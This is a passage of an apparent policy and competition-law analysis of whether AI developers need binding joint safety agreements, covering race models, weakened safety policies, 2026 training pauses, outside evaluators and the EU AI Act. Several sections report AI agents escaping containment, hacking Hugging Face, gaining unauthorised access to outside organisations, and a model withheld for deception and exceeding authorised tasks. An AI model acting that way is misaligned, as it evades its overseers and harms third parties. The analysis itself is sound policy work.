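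If only one developer follows the rule, its rivals also slow down, but much less. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one under the common rule. If that estimate were accurate, action by one developer would clearly be "significantly less effective" in the Commission's sense. A voluntary pledge by all three would also fail, since each would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits in September 2026. The accord carries no penalties and does not limit speed.

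However, Gan assumed the strength of the race rather than measuring it. He supposed that developers racing each other use half their computing power on capability, and calculated how much the prize must depend on speed to make them do so. If arriving early matters half as much, they use 8% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe without a rule is 49%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Developers who relied on this model would have to show that their race is as intense as the one Gan assumed.

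Gan's common rule also binds everybody, whoever imposes it, so the model gives no reason to prefer a private contract to a law. The model includes an alternative that doesn't limit speed. If every developer immediately published its findings about how to make AI models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan accepts that in practice publication would be late and incomplete, and that rivals abroad could use the findings too.

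Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about promises without penalties. Gan's developers choose one level of effort and keep to it, but the two firms in this model can change speed or stop at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

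The outcome depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and both prefer it that way.
- If it is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may both race or both keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is higher still, keeping pace is stable and racing regardless is not.

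If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The range between them resembles the second game. Each firm can keep pace with safety research for as long as the other does, and race if the other races. The threat of a renewed race deters both from racing, even without a contract.

The arrangement can break down if firms make progress in secret. At a constant hazard of 0.9, with future profits discounted at the rate Fudenberg and Koh use in their example, each firm gets 0.40 from keeping pace and 0.34 from an open race. A firm that races in secret gets 0.34 if its rival notices at once, but this rises toward 0.42 the longer the rival takes to notice. If the delay is long enough, the firm gets more than 0.40 by racing in secret, and the second game becomes the first. An outside evaluator who sees a developer's unreleased models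 could shorten the delay and restore the second game.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowledge of rivals' progress is dangerous because teams can respond to it only by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that races, so knowledge deters cheating. Openness is therefore most likely to help if developers can detect a breach and react before it gives anyone a decisive lead. If they can, verification may be indispensable, but a binding limit on speed may not be. Deterrence could be harder with more than two developers, since a firm that resumes racing to punish one rival also ends the arrangement with all the others.

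### How AI differs from washing machines and chickens

The firms in the sustainability cases feared losing customers to cheaper rivals. AI developers fear this too, but much of what they give up for safety is time, which is harder to recover than money. Alder, the firm in the earlier example, could raise its price by €10 to cover the cost of its improvement, but a developer that releases a model three months late cannot charge for the months it missed. This strengthens the first-mover argument, particularly for a measure that delays a release.

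How much a race strengthens the case for a binding agreement depends on the developer's lead. A three-month delay would lose first place for a developer that is a week ahead, but not for one that is six months ahead. Slowing down may also delay a developer less than expected. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the computing power it devotes to capability takes 22 months instead of 18, because its total computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Being first is not always an advantage either. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants to a market can benefit from the leader's research, know more about what customers want and face less uncertainty about regulation. Their argument requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but they do not claim that AI developers have one.

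A lead in AI may also compound, because better models help to build the next ones. A supermarket that loses customers over the price of chicken can cut the price and win them back, but a developer that falls behind may fall further behind. This difference most strengthens the case for a binding agreement. If one breakthrough could put a developer years ahead, its rivals would have no later round in which to punish it, and so the threat of punishment that sustains cooperation in a repeated game would disappear.

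If the race has no finish line and developers keep overtaking one another, that threat remains. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race and take the possibility seriously. Gan's figures lie somewhere in between. A developer with a year's lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. That is a large advantage, but far from a guarantee. Developers who argue that they need a binding agreement because leads compound would have to say how fast they compound, and explain why earlier leads did or did not last.

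The third difference weakens the argument, because a careless AI developer may be among the first victims of its own model, whereas a manufacturer of wasteful washing machines suffers little from the electricity they use. The risk that an agent will delete its files or attack its customers gives the developer a direct reason to be careful, and may put it in the second or even the third game. The larger the share of the harm that falls on the careless developer in particular, the weaker its claim to need an agreement.

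Two things limit this effect. First, some of the harm falls on everybody, and a developer that can avoid only its own contribution has less reason to pay for safety. In Gan's model, each of the three developers takes account of only a third of the harm its speed adds. Second, a company cannot lose more than it has, so bankruptcy costs its owners the same whether the disaster does €100 billion or €1 trillion of damage to others. The owners may therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes. This makes the first-mover argument stronger for catastrophic risks than for everyday failures, although developers can prove much less about catastrophes.

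Drug companies, like AI developers, race to be first, but they do not compete by neglecting safety. The most plausible explanation Askell and colleagues give is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Han and colleagues similarly contrast AI with vaccines. A company that skips safety trials cannot profit from being first, because it needs approval before it can sell its vaccine, whereas the winner of an AI race can in most cases deploy its system without such approval.

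## What AI developers have done alone under competitive pressure

Since 2025 the leading AI developers have weakened some of their safety promises and cited their competitors as the reason. In 2026 the same companies delayed models, paused training and invited in outside inspectors, although no agreement obliged them to. Developers who argue that a joint commitment is indispensable would have to show from this record that competitive pressure erodes safety. They would also have to show that a developer acting alone cannot make up for the effect, either because the developer would lose too much or because its restraint would achieve too little.

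### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented retreat is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under such a policy, a developer tests each model for dangerous capabilities and promises not to release one that is too risky until it has adequate safeguards. The promise had some effect. Because its evaluators thought Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with stricter protections than it had used before, and did not wait for its rivals to do the same.

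In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary, the company replaced the commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also separated the measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry.

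That separation would interest a competition authority, because Anthropic was in effect listing the precautions it did not expect to take alone. It probably did not write the list with an exemption in mind, since it did so more than six months before Amodei called for coordination and an antitrust waiver. But Anthropic was also explaining why it had withdrawn a promise, and it would look better blaming pressure from rivals than its own interest in revenue.

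Rivals may not have been the only source of pressure on Anthropic. Controlplane Labs, a blog, points out that Anthropic changed its policy in the same week that the US government was pressing it to weaken its safety commitments during negotiations with the Pentagon. Anthropic says the two were unrelated. The cause matters for indispensability because an agreement between developers would not obviously protect them from a customer's demands.

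The earlier promise was also conditional. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Controlplane Labs reads the 2026 version as a promise to pause only if Anthropic is ahead of its competitors.

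### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar exception, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

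Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. The exception would let OpenAI lower its rate to 80%, but not to 60%. If every other developer had the same exception, one careless company could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards, though none would go quite as low as that company.

Google DeepMind makes a broader reservation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It says that some precautions have much less value to society unless all relevant developers take them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

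These clauses show that developers foresaw pressure to lower their standards, but not that any developer has lowered a safeguard because of a rival. An authority would learn much more from a case in which OpenAI had invoked its exception and published its reasons.

### Less time for testing

Evidence about conduct comes mainly from journalists. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing and reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, whereas earlier testers had several months. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

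Insiders' accounts of shorter testing are better evidence of erosion than a clause in a policy, because they concern something the company did and the insiders had no commercial reason to reveal it. But shorter tests are not always worse, and OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. We would need to know whether the shorter tests missed dangers that the longer ones would have found.

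Even if they did, it would not follow that developers need an agreement on testing time. If OpenAI shortened its tests to release a model a few weeks earlier, it could presumably have kept the longer tests and released the model later. Whether an agreement was needed depends on how much OpenAI would have lost by waiting.

### Too expensive, or useless

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly justify these exceptions by saying that restraint by one company would achieve little. This differs from first-mover disadvantage, where a firm would lose too much by going first. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint one, but objected that it would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. Anthropic argued that a meaningful pause would need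 several well-resourced labs, with rules on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it.

In competition law, the two claims support different arguments. A developer that would lose too much by acting alone can argue that doing so is not economically practicable, as Ford and Volkswagen did with their people carrier. A developer whose restraint would achieve little has to argue that acting alone is significantly less effective than an agreement, which it can do even if it is rich enough to pause for a year.

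How much a developer can reduce risk by acting alone depends on the danger. Suppose each of four developers has a 1% chance per year of letting a model escape and do serious damage. If one of them eliminates its own risk, the chance of at least one accident falls from about 3.9% to 3.0%. That is roughly a quarter of the reduction all four could achieve together, and it requires no one else's consent. If the danger is instead that a terrorist will use whichever model is least guarded, one developer's safeguards achieve almost nothing as long as an equally capable unguarded model is available.

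The argument that acting alone would not help is therefore a poor excuse for a developer to neglect the security of its own models. It is more convincing as a reason for wanting other developers to adopt the same safeguards against misuse. For slowing development, its strength falls between these two cases and depends on how close the other developers are and whether they would slow down too.

### Delays and pauses in 2026

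Developers held back several times in 2026 without a joint commitment. The main cases are these.

| Measure | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Published commercial effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | A leap in hacking ability | April to June, when a model of the same class went on general release | None |
| Meta delays its Muse agent | Safety and security concerns | Several months, until September | None |
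| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Announced four weeks after it disclosed its agents' escape | Two weeks from 18 August | None |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Planned for October; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | None |
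| Anthropic delays pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, from November to January | Share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement |

"None" means that the company does not appear to have published any estimate of lost sales. A delay may still have lost the company customers who would otherwise have joined, and outsiders cannot see those losses.

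OpenAI's two training pauses are weak evidence that a developer would pause as a precaution. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a pause that followed a failure of the company's own containment, and the August pause came soon after a worse failure. A company that has just lost control of a model has strong reasons to stop and repair the damage, whatever its rivals do. It faces angry victims and possibly lawsuits, and it may not know whether the next training run would also go wrong. The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop for about two weeks without a pact, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop for three months when nothing had gone wrong.

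The Mythos restriction was more precautionary. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others could use a similar model to attack it. But Anthropic could probably wait without much competitive risk. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. A developer with a lead of that size risks much less by waiting two months than one whose rivals are a few weeks behind. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

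There is no sign that the restriction did lasting commercial harm. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was beating OpenAI. These results don't show what Anthropic would have earned by selling Mythos to everyone in April, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer can no longer compete if it holds back a model for two months.

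OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example to the case in the specimen agreement, in which a developer keeps a model off the market after it fails a test. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, had said the model fell short of the company's standards. It also reported that the Wall Street Journal had described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI withheld the model although no rival had promised to do the same. However, a business customer would soon notice an agent that deceived it or exceeded its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to sell one. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how a developer would treat a model that works well for its customers but could help somebody else build a weapon.

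### Outside evaluators

In September, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and Altman matched the promise within a day. According to Constantin, the evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found.

Anthropic has since kept at least part of the promise. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year earlier. The researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

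Karpf doubts that evaluators without legal powers can be effective. He points out that bank supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the AI evaluators, and how much, when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned much less, he argues, would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before it collapsed, and quotes another critic's view that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

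METR's November findings count a little against this. They gave Anthropic's critics an argument, and METR published them within weeks of the company's stock market debut, when embarrassment would have cost the company money. But investors may not mind learning that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before. A finding that a profitable model was unsafe to sell would be a harder test.

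If voluntary evaluators are too weak, as Karpf argues, developers cannot rely on them as a substitute for a joint commitment, which supports the case that the commitment is indispensable. But an evaluator that four developers appoint and pay together would not necessarily be more independent than one that a single developer pays. Karpf proposes government enforcement instead.

### Anthropic's steps in November

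The most informative and most recent case is Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described the first steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily to follow them. Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. To improve safety, it also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026).

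OpenAI paused in response to safety incidents, but Amodei says no such incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The delay also involved real resources. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from teams that build and run its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

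Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, a six-week delay could use up nearly half of it. The delay would use up less if the staff who stayed on model-building found other ways to make progress.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. On the day of the announcement, they rose 15.9% and closed at $106.45. The price would probably have fallen if investors had expected the delay to seriously damage Anthropic's future profits.

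One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, though. Amodei announced the delay together with proposals for legislation, which investors may have thought would burden competitors more than Anthropic. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed rumours that weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in using AI to break encryption. Investors who believed the rumours might have bought shares because of them, and might even have taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be.

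The figure most relevant to whether developers can act alone is the 14 days Anthropic will wait before letting a significantly more powerful model help build the next one. Amodei recommended waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on developers to balance safety with investors' demands for new models.

If that explanation is right, Anthropic thinks the remaining 46 to 76 days of waiting are desirable but will not add them alone. That would be good evidence for a joint commitment, because it concerns one company and one precisely defined measure. But Anthropic calls the 14 days a trial and may lengthen the wait, so the figure might reflect caution about an untested rule rather than fear of rivals. An authority could ask for the internal papers in which Anthropic chose 14 days. If they estimated how many customers Anthropic would lose with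 a 60-day wait, they would be stronger evidence than any public essay.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He offers this as proof of good faith, but it does not help show that joint commitments are indispensable. If Anthropic made these sacrifices and is still among the leaders, a developer can evidently survive more restraint than the race argument implies.

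### The view that competition makes AI safer

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks developers have enough reason to be careful without an agreement. On 15 September, three days after Amodei's first essay, he wrote that people won't want to use agents that "don't do what they ask", so labs have a strong incentive to make their models more aligned (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He added that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He gave the example of Muse, an AI agent whose release Meta delayed for several months. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

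Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia similarly said that a company that notices its product is unsafe should pause and fix it, but should otherwise "run as fast as [it] can". This assumes the company will notice in time. A developer that tested for a week would miss dangerous capabilities that take two months to find, as one did in the testing of GPT-4.

Zuckerberg's argument about customers holds for whether a product obeys its users, which they notice, but not for harm to people who never chose the product. Liability could give developers a reason to prevent that harm if courts reliably made them pay for it, at least for accidents too small to bankrupt them. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as suggesting that the agency could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm. If so, stronger enforcement of existing law would be another alternative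 to a pact.

Like Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang have a stake in this debate. A company that wants to keep developing quickly benefits from the view that nobody needs to slow down, and Nvidia sells chips to the competing developers. Still, Meta did delay Muse, and Zuckerberg's explanation for the delay is at least consistent with what happened.

Amodei agrees with part of this view. His "Race to the Top" depends on competition, mostly for staff. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

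If recruitment spreads good practice as Amodei describes, it weakens the claim that only an agreement can do so. It also gives a competition authority another reason to object to an agreed level of safety, because researchers cannot reward the more careful employer if all employers have promised to be equally careful. But recruitment will only spread practices that attract researchers more than they deter investors, and Amodei still regards the commercial race to the bottom as "very real".

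He also admits that although leading gives a company more influence over its competitors' practices, getting ahead speeds up the whole field. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, summarising an Axios report, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent critic of the AI companies. Tegmark says the companies helped create the race by stalling regulation for years, and that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law.

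The same page describes a surge of customers after a principled stand. Anthropic went to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the days after it refused the Pentagon's demands. This supports the idea that the public rewards responsible behaviour, but app downloads are weak evidence of how many business contracts a delayed model might lose. The public can also notice a refusal of government demands much more easily than an extra month of testing.

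### Teresa Ribera's position

The most important sceptic in Europe is Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for competition. In a speech at a competition law conference at Fordham University in New York on 17 September, she argued that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. She called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable" in the speech, which the Commission published as "Building a democratic, competitive and sustainable future for artificial intelligence".

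Ribera does not think competition is enough. laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026) reports that three days earlier she had warned of the high concentration of economic power and defended European regulation as a way to identify quickly where AI might cause problems. RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) reports that she also said the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries. She thus proposes to address dangerous AI with open markets and public rules, which leaves no obvious place for a pact among the leading companies.

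There is a good argument for Ribera's view of competition. When customers can choose among several developers, no single company's mistake affects all of them, and a careful newcomer can win business from a careless leader. The main reply is that more developers can also make the race more dangerous, since safety falls as the number of teams rises in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Ribera's argument is most convincing for risks that come from dependence on one powerful supplier, and least convincing for an accident that any one of many developers could cause.

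The speech suggests that developers should not expect the Commission to assume that coordination is necessary. It is not a ruling, though, and they could still try to prove that their agreement meets the conditions of Article 101(3) TFEU. US officials have also been cautious. At Fordham, a senior official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

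A company could consistently make both requests, because it might want a temporary agreement until a law is in force. But making both gives it two chances to obtain limits that would also bind its rivals, so an authority has reason to look closely at what the company would gain.

### How much the record can prove

A developer that blames its rivals for its own weaker safety policy may be telling the truth, but it would have reason to say the same if it only wanted to sell more. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's June proposal to slow down was genuine and thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. The November delay makes that harder to believe, though it was only six weeks.

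The evidence of restraint has the opposite bias. Companies rarely publicise their shortcuts as they do their good deeds, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are. Developers will also have taken the precautions that competition allowed, and a list of delays leaves out the ones it prevented. Six cases of voluntary restraint therefore do not show that developers can do everything necessary on their own.

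The record supports a moderate conclusion on the first premise: developers have changed or qualified their promises with competitors in mind, and at least one has reportedly cut testing time under pressure to release. On the second premise, the record shows that developers acting alone can manage pauses of about two weeks and delays of up to several months. None of the cases involves a developer that waited alone, lost a measurable number of customers to less careful rivals and gave up the precaution as a result. The first-mover argument predicts such cases, and the Commission found this kind of failed attempt persuasive in its washing machine example.

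The developers are better able to produce such evidence now than they were a year ago. OpenAI knows which customers reduced their spending when GPT-6.1 Astra did not appear in October, and how many came back after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. By the spring, Anthropic will know whether customers left during its delay. To separate the effect of the delay from other causes, each company could compare customers who needed the new model's abilities with those who did not, and look at what rivals released in the same weeks. If the losses were small, a joint commitment on delays of that length would be hard to defend, but large losses would support one, at least for delays of that length or longer.

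Amodei warned in November that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. His warning also limits what developers can ask for. If unilateral promises are unreliable because the companies can change them, a joint promise between the same companies is more reliable only if somebody can enforce it.

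### Conditional commitments

A developer that will not act alone can promise to act if its rivals do, which requires no contract. OpenAI's exception also depends on what rivals do, but it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if one of them is careless. A promise to become more careful when rivals do would directly address the first-mover disadvantage.

Suppose a developer waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. It publishes a commitment to extend the wait to 60 days once two of its three main rivals publish the same commitment. It loses nothing if nobody responds. If two rivals do, all three wait 60 days, and none has to do so alone.

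If each developer promised to start waiting only once two others had started, they could all stay at 14 days indefinitely even though they all wanted 60. Making the promise depend on publication avoids this. The developers would also need to know that the others were keeping their word. Outsiders cannot normally see which model a company uses for its own research, but evaluators with access to each company could check.

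A published commitment is easier to withdraw than a contract, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its promise to pause. Unless customers could enforce the commitment, a developer would have to make it credible in some other way, such as by promising six months' notice of any change. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators was a simpler case, because Anthropic had already committed itself and its commitment did not depend on OpenAI's response.

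### When a public signal becomes coordination

Companies cannot avoid Article 101(1) TFEU merely by making their promises to one another in public. The Court of Justice explained in *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers, that each firm must decide its own conduct independently. A firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that aims to influence their conduct or reveals its own plans. Such contact can amount to a concerted practice.

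A genuine announcement to customers is usually safe. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court held that producers' quarterly price announcements to customers did not in themselves break the rule, because they did not reduce each producer's uncertainty about what the others would do. It also held that similar prices do not prove coordination unless coordination is the only plausible explanation for them.

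The Commission was more worried about container shipping, where fourteen lines regularly announced intended price increases that did not bind them and told customers little about the final price. It feared that the lines were using the announcements to test whether rivals would follow. In 2016 it accepted their commitments to change the practice, without finding that they had broken the law. Under its Horizontal Guidelines, a public announcement is not normally a concerted practice, but it may be part of one if competitors respond with announcements of their own and adjust their plans to each other's.

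Anthropic's six-week delay looks unilateral on this approach. Amodei said what his company would do whether or not anybody copied it, and customers and investors had good reason to want to know when to expect the next model. If OpenAI read the announcement and independently decided to delay a model too, it would only be adapting to a competitor's conduct.

A pledge such as "We will wait 60 days if two of our rivals do" is much riskier. The condition is of little use to customers, who cannot fulfil it, and its obvious audience is the rivals. If two of them then publish the same pledge and all three start to wait, each has removed the others' uncertainty about how fast it will develop its models. That uncertainty concerns technical development, which the treaty mentions by name, and a court might well find a concerted practice.

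The September statements fall between these cases. Constantin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as publicly agreeing to a common commitment, and the plaintiffs in the American class action allege an agreement to slow down. But a shared commitment to admit evaluators does not itself limit what either company may develop or sell. Altman's agreement that the industry should "pace the frontier" comes closer to addressing such a limit, though it set no date or speed. If developers each announced the same 14-day wait and then lengthened it in step, their decisions would be harder to explain as independent.

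Developers could reduce the risk by making their promises depend on something other than each other's conduct, such as an evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous. But that would remove the assurance that rivals will slow down too, which is the reason to make a promise depend on their conduct. If a court treated such a conditional commitment as coordination, the developers would need an exemption for it under Article 101(3) TFEU. The commitment could still count against a stricter pact, because an authority could cite it as a milder form of coordination and ask why the developers also needed a contract with financial penalties.

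## Whether the AI Act makes private agreements unnecessary

Developers do not need to agree with one another to do what the law already requires of each of them. The EU's AI Act has imposed safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The duties cover testing fairly well but barely address the speed of development, so they weaken the case for joint commitments on testing much more than the case for joint commitments on speed.

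### When the law already requires it

In paragraph 564 of the Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission does not accept that firms need an agreement to ensure they meet a specific obligation under EU or national law, because the legislature has already decided that each firm must comply individually. If a law required Alder and its three rivals to adopt the €10 improvement, none of them could undercut the others by leaving it out, so Alder would have no first-mover disadvantage to overcome.

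The rule is in the sustainability chapter, but its reasoning does not depend on the environment, so it should also apply to AI safety. The word "specific" could matter, though, because a law that merely told developers to be careful would leave open how much testing is enough. An agreement that settled that question could add to the law.

Paragraph 565 gives two exceptions. An agreement may still be indispensable if regulation deals with only part of a market failure, for instance because the firms want to meet a substantially higher standard than the law sets. It may also be indispensable if it achieves the law's goal more cheaply or quickly, provided that the regulation allows this and the firms meet all its requirements. Suppose four developers each had to spend €40 million on building tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons. Building one set together for €60 million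 would cut their total spending from €160 million to €60 million without lowering any standard.

An agreement that fits an exception still has to pass the rest of the indispensability test.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Constantin points out that much of what Amodei called for in September was already law in Europe, and that the EU did not change these duties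 when it simplified other parts of the Act in the summer of 2026.

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the chapter promises to examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. Otherwise it must fix the model, restrict it or keep it off the market. It must also give the AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. After a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to send a first report.

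By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI, now SpaceXAI, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign at all. Refusing does not release a company from Article 55. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way. (Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU.)

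Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code already gives developers some of what they might want from a joint commitment. Each company makes its promise to the Commission, not to its rivals, but every company can see who else has signed. If the developers are in a stag hunt, where each will be careful as long as the others are, this may be all the assurance they need, provided they trust the AI Office to check compliance. Developers who want common tests could also ask the AI Office to add them when it revises the Code, and would then not need a contract among themselves.

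### The specimen agreement compared with the Act

The specimen agreement from the start of this discussion has five terms, and none of them simply repeats the law.

| Term | What the Act and the Code already require | What the agreement would add | Already required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Common tests | Each developer tests its own models by state-of-the-art methods | The same tests for all four | Partly |
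| (b) No release until the model passes | Each signatory of the Code holds back a model whose risks exceed its own limits | A shared pass mark | Partly |
| (c) 90-day wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | No waiting period | The whole wait | No |
| (d) Telling the others about failed tests | Each developer reports to the AI Office | The same information for competitors | No |
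| (e) Financial penalty | The Commission can fine breaches of the Act | A penalty for breaking terms that go beyond the Act | Partly |

The overlap reduces the benefit that the developers can claim. Suppose the four developers would release ten dangerous models over five years without any testing. If the tests that the Act requires would stop seven of these and common tests would stop eight, the developers would have to justify term (a) by the one additional model stopped.

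Term (b) might add more, because the Code lets each signatory set its own limits. One company might accept a model that raises a novice's chance of building a biological weapon from 1% to 2%, while another accepts a rise only to 1.1%. Both could be following the Code, unless the AI Office objected to the looser limit. A shared pass mark at 1.1% could count as a "substantially higher" standard under paragraph 565, but one at 2% would add nothing and might encourage the stricter company to loosen its limit.

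### Research and testing before release

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. This gap became important in the summer of 2026, because the agents that attacked outside organisations did so during tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. (The Act does cover testing "in real world conditions", but it defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these systems to escape.)

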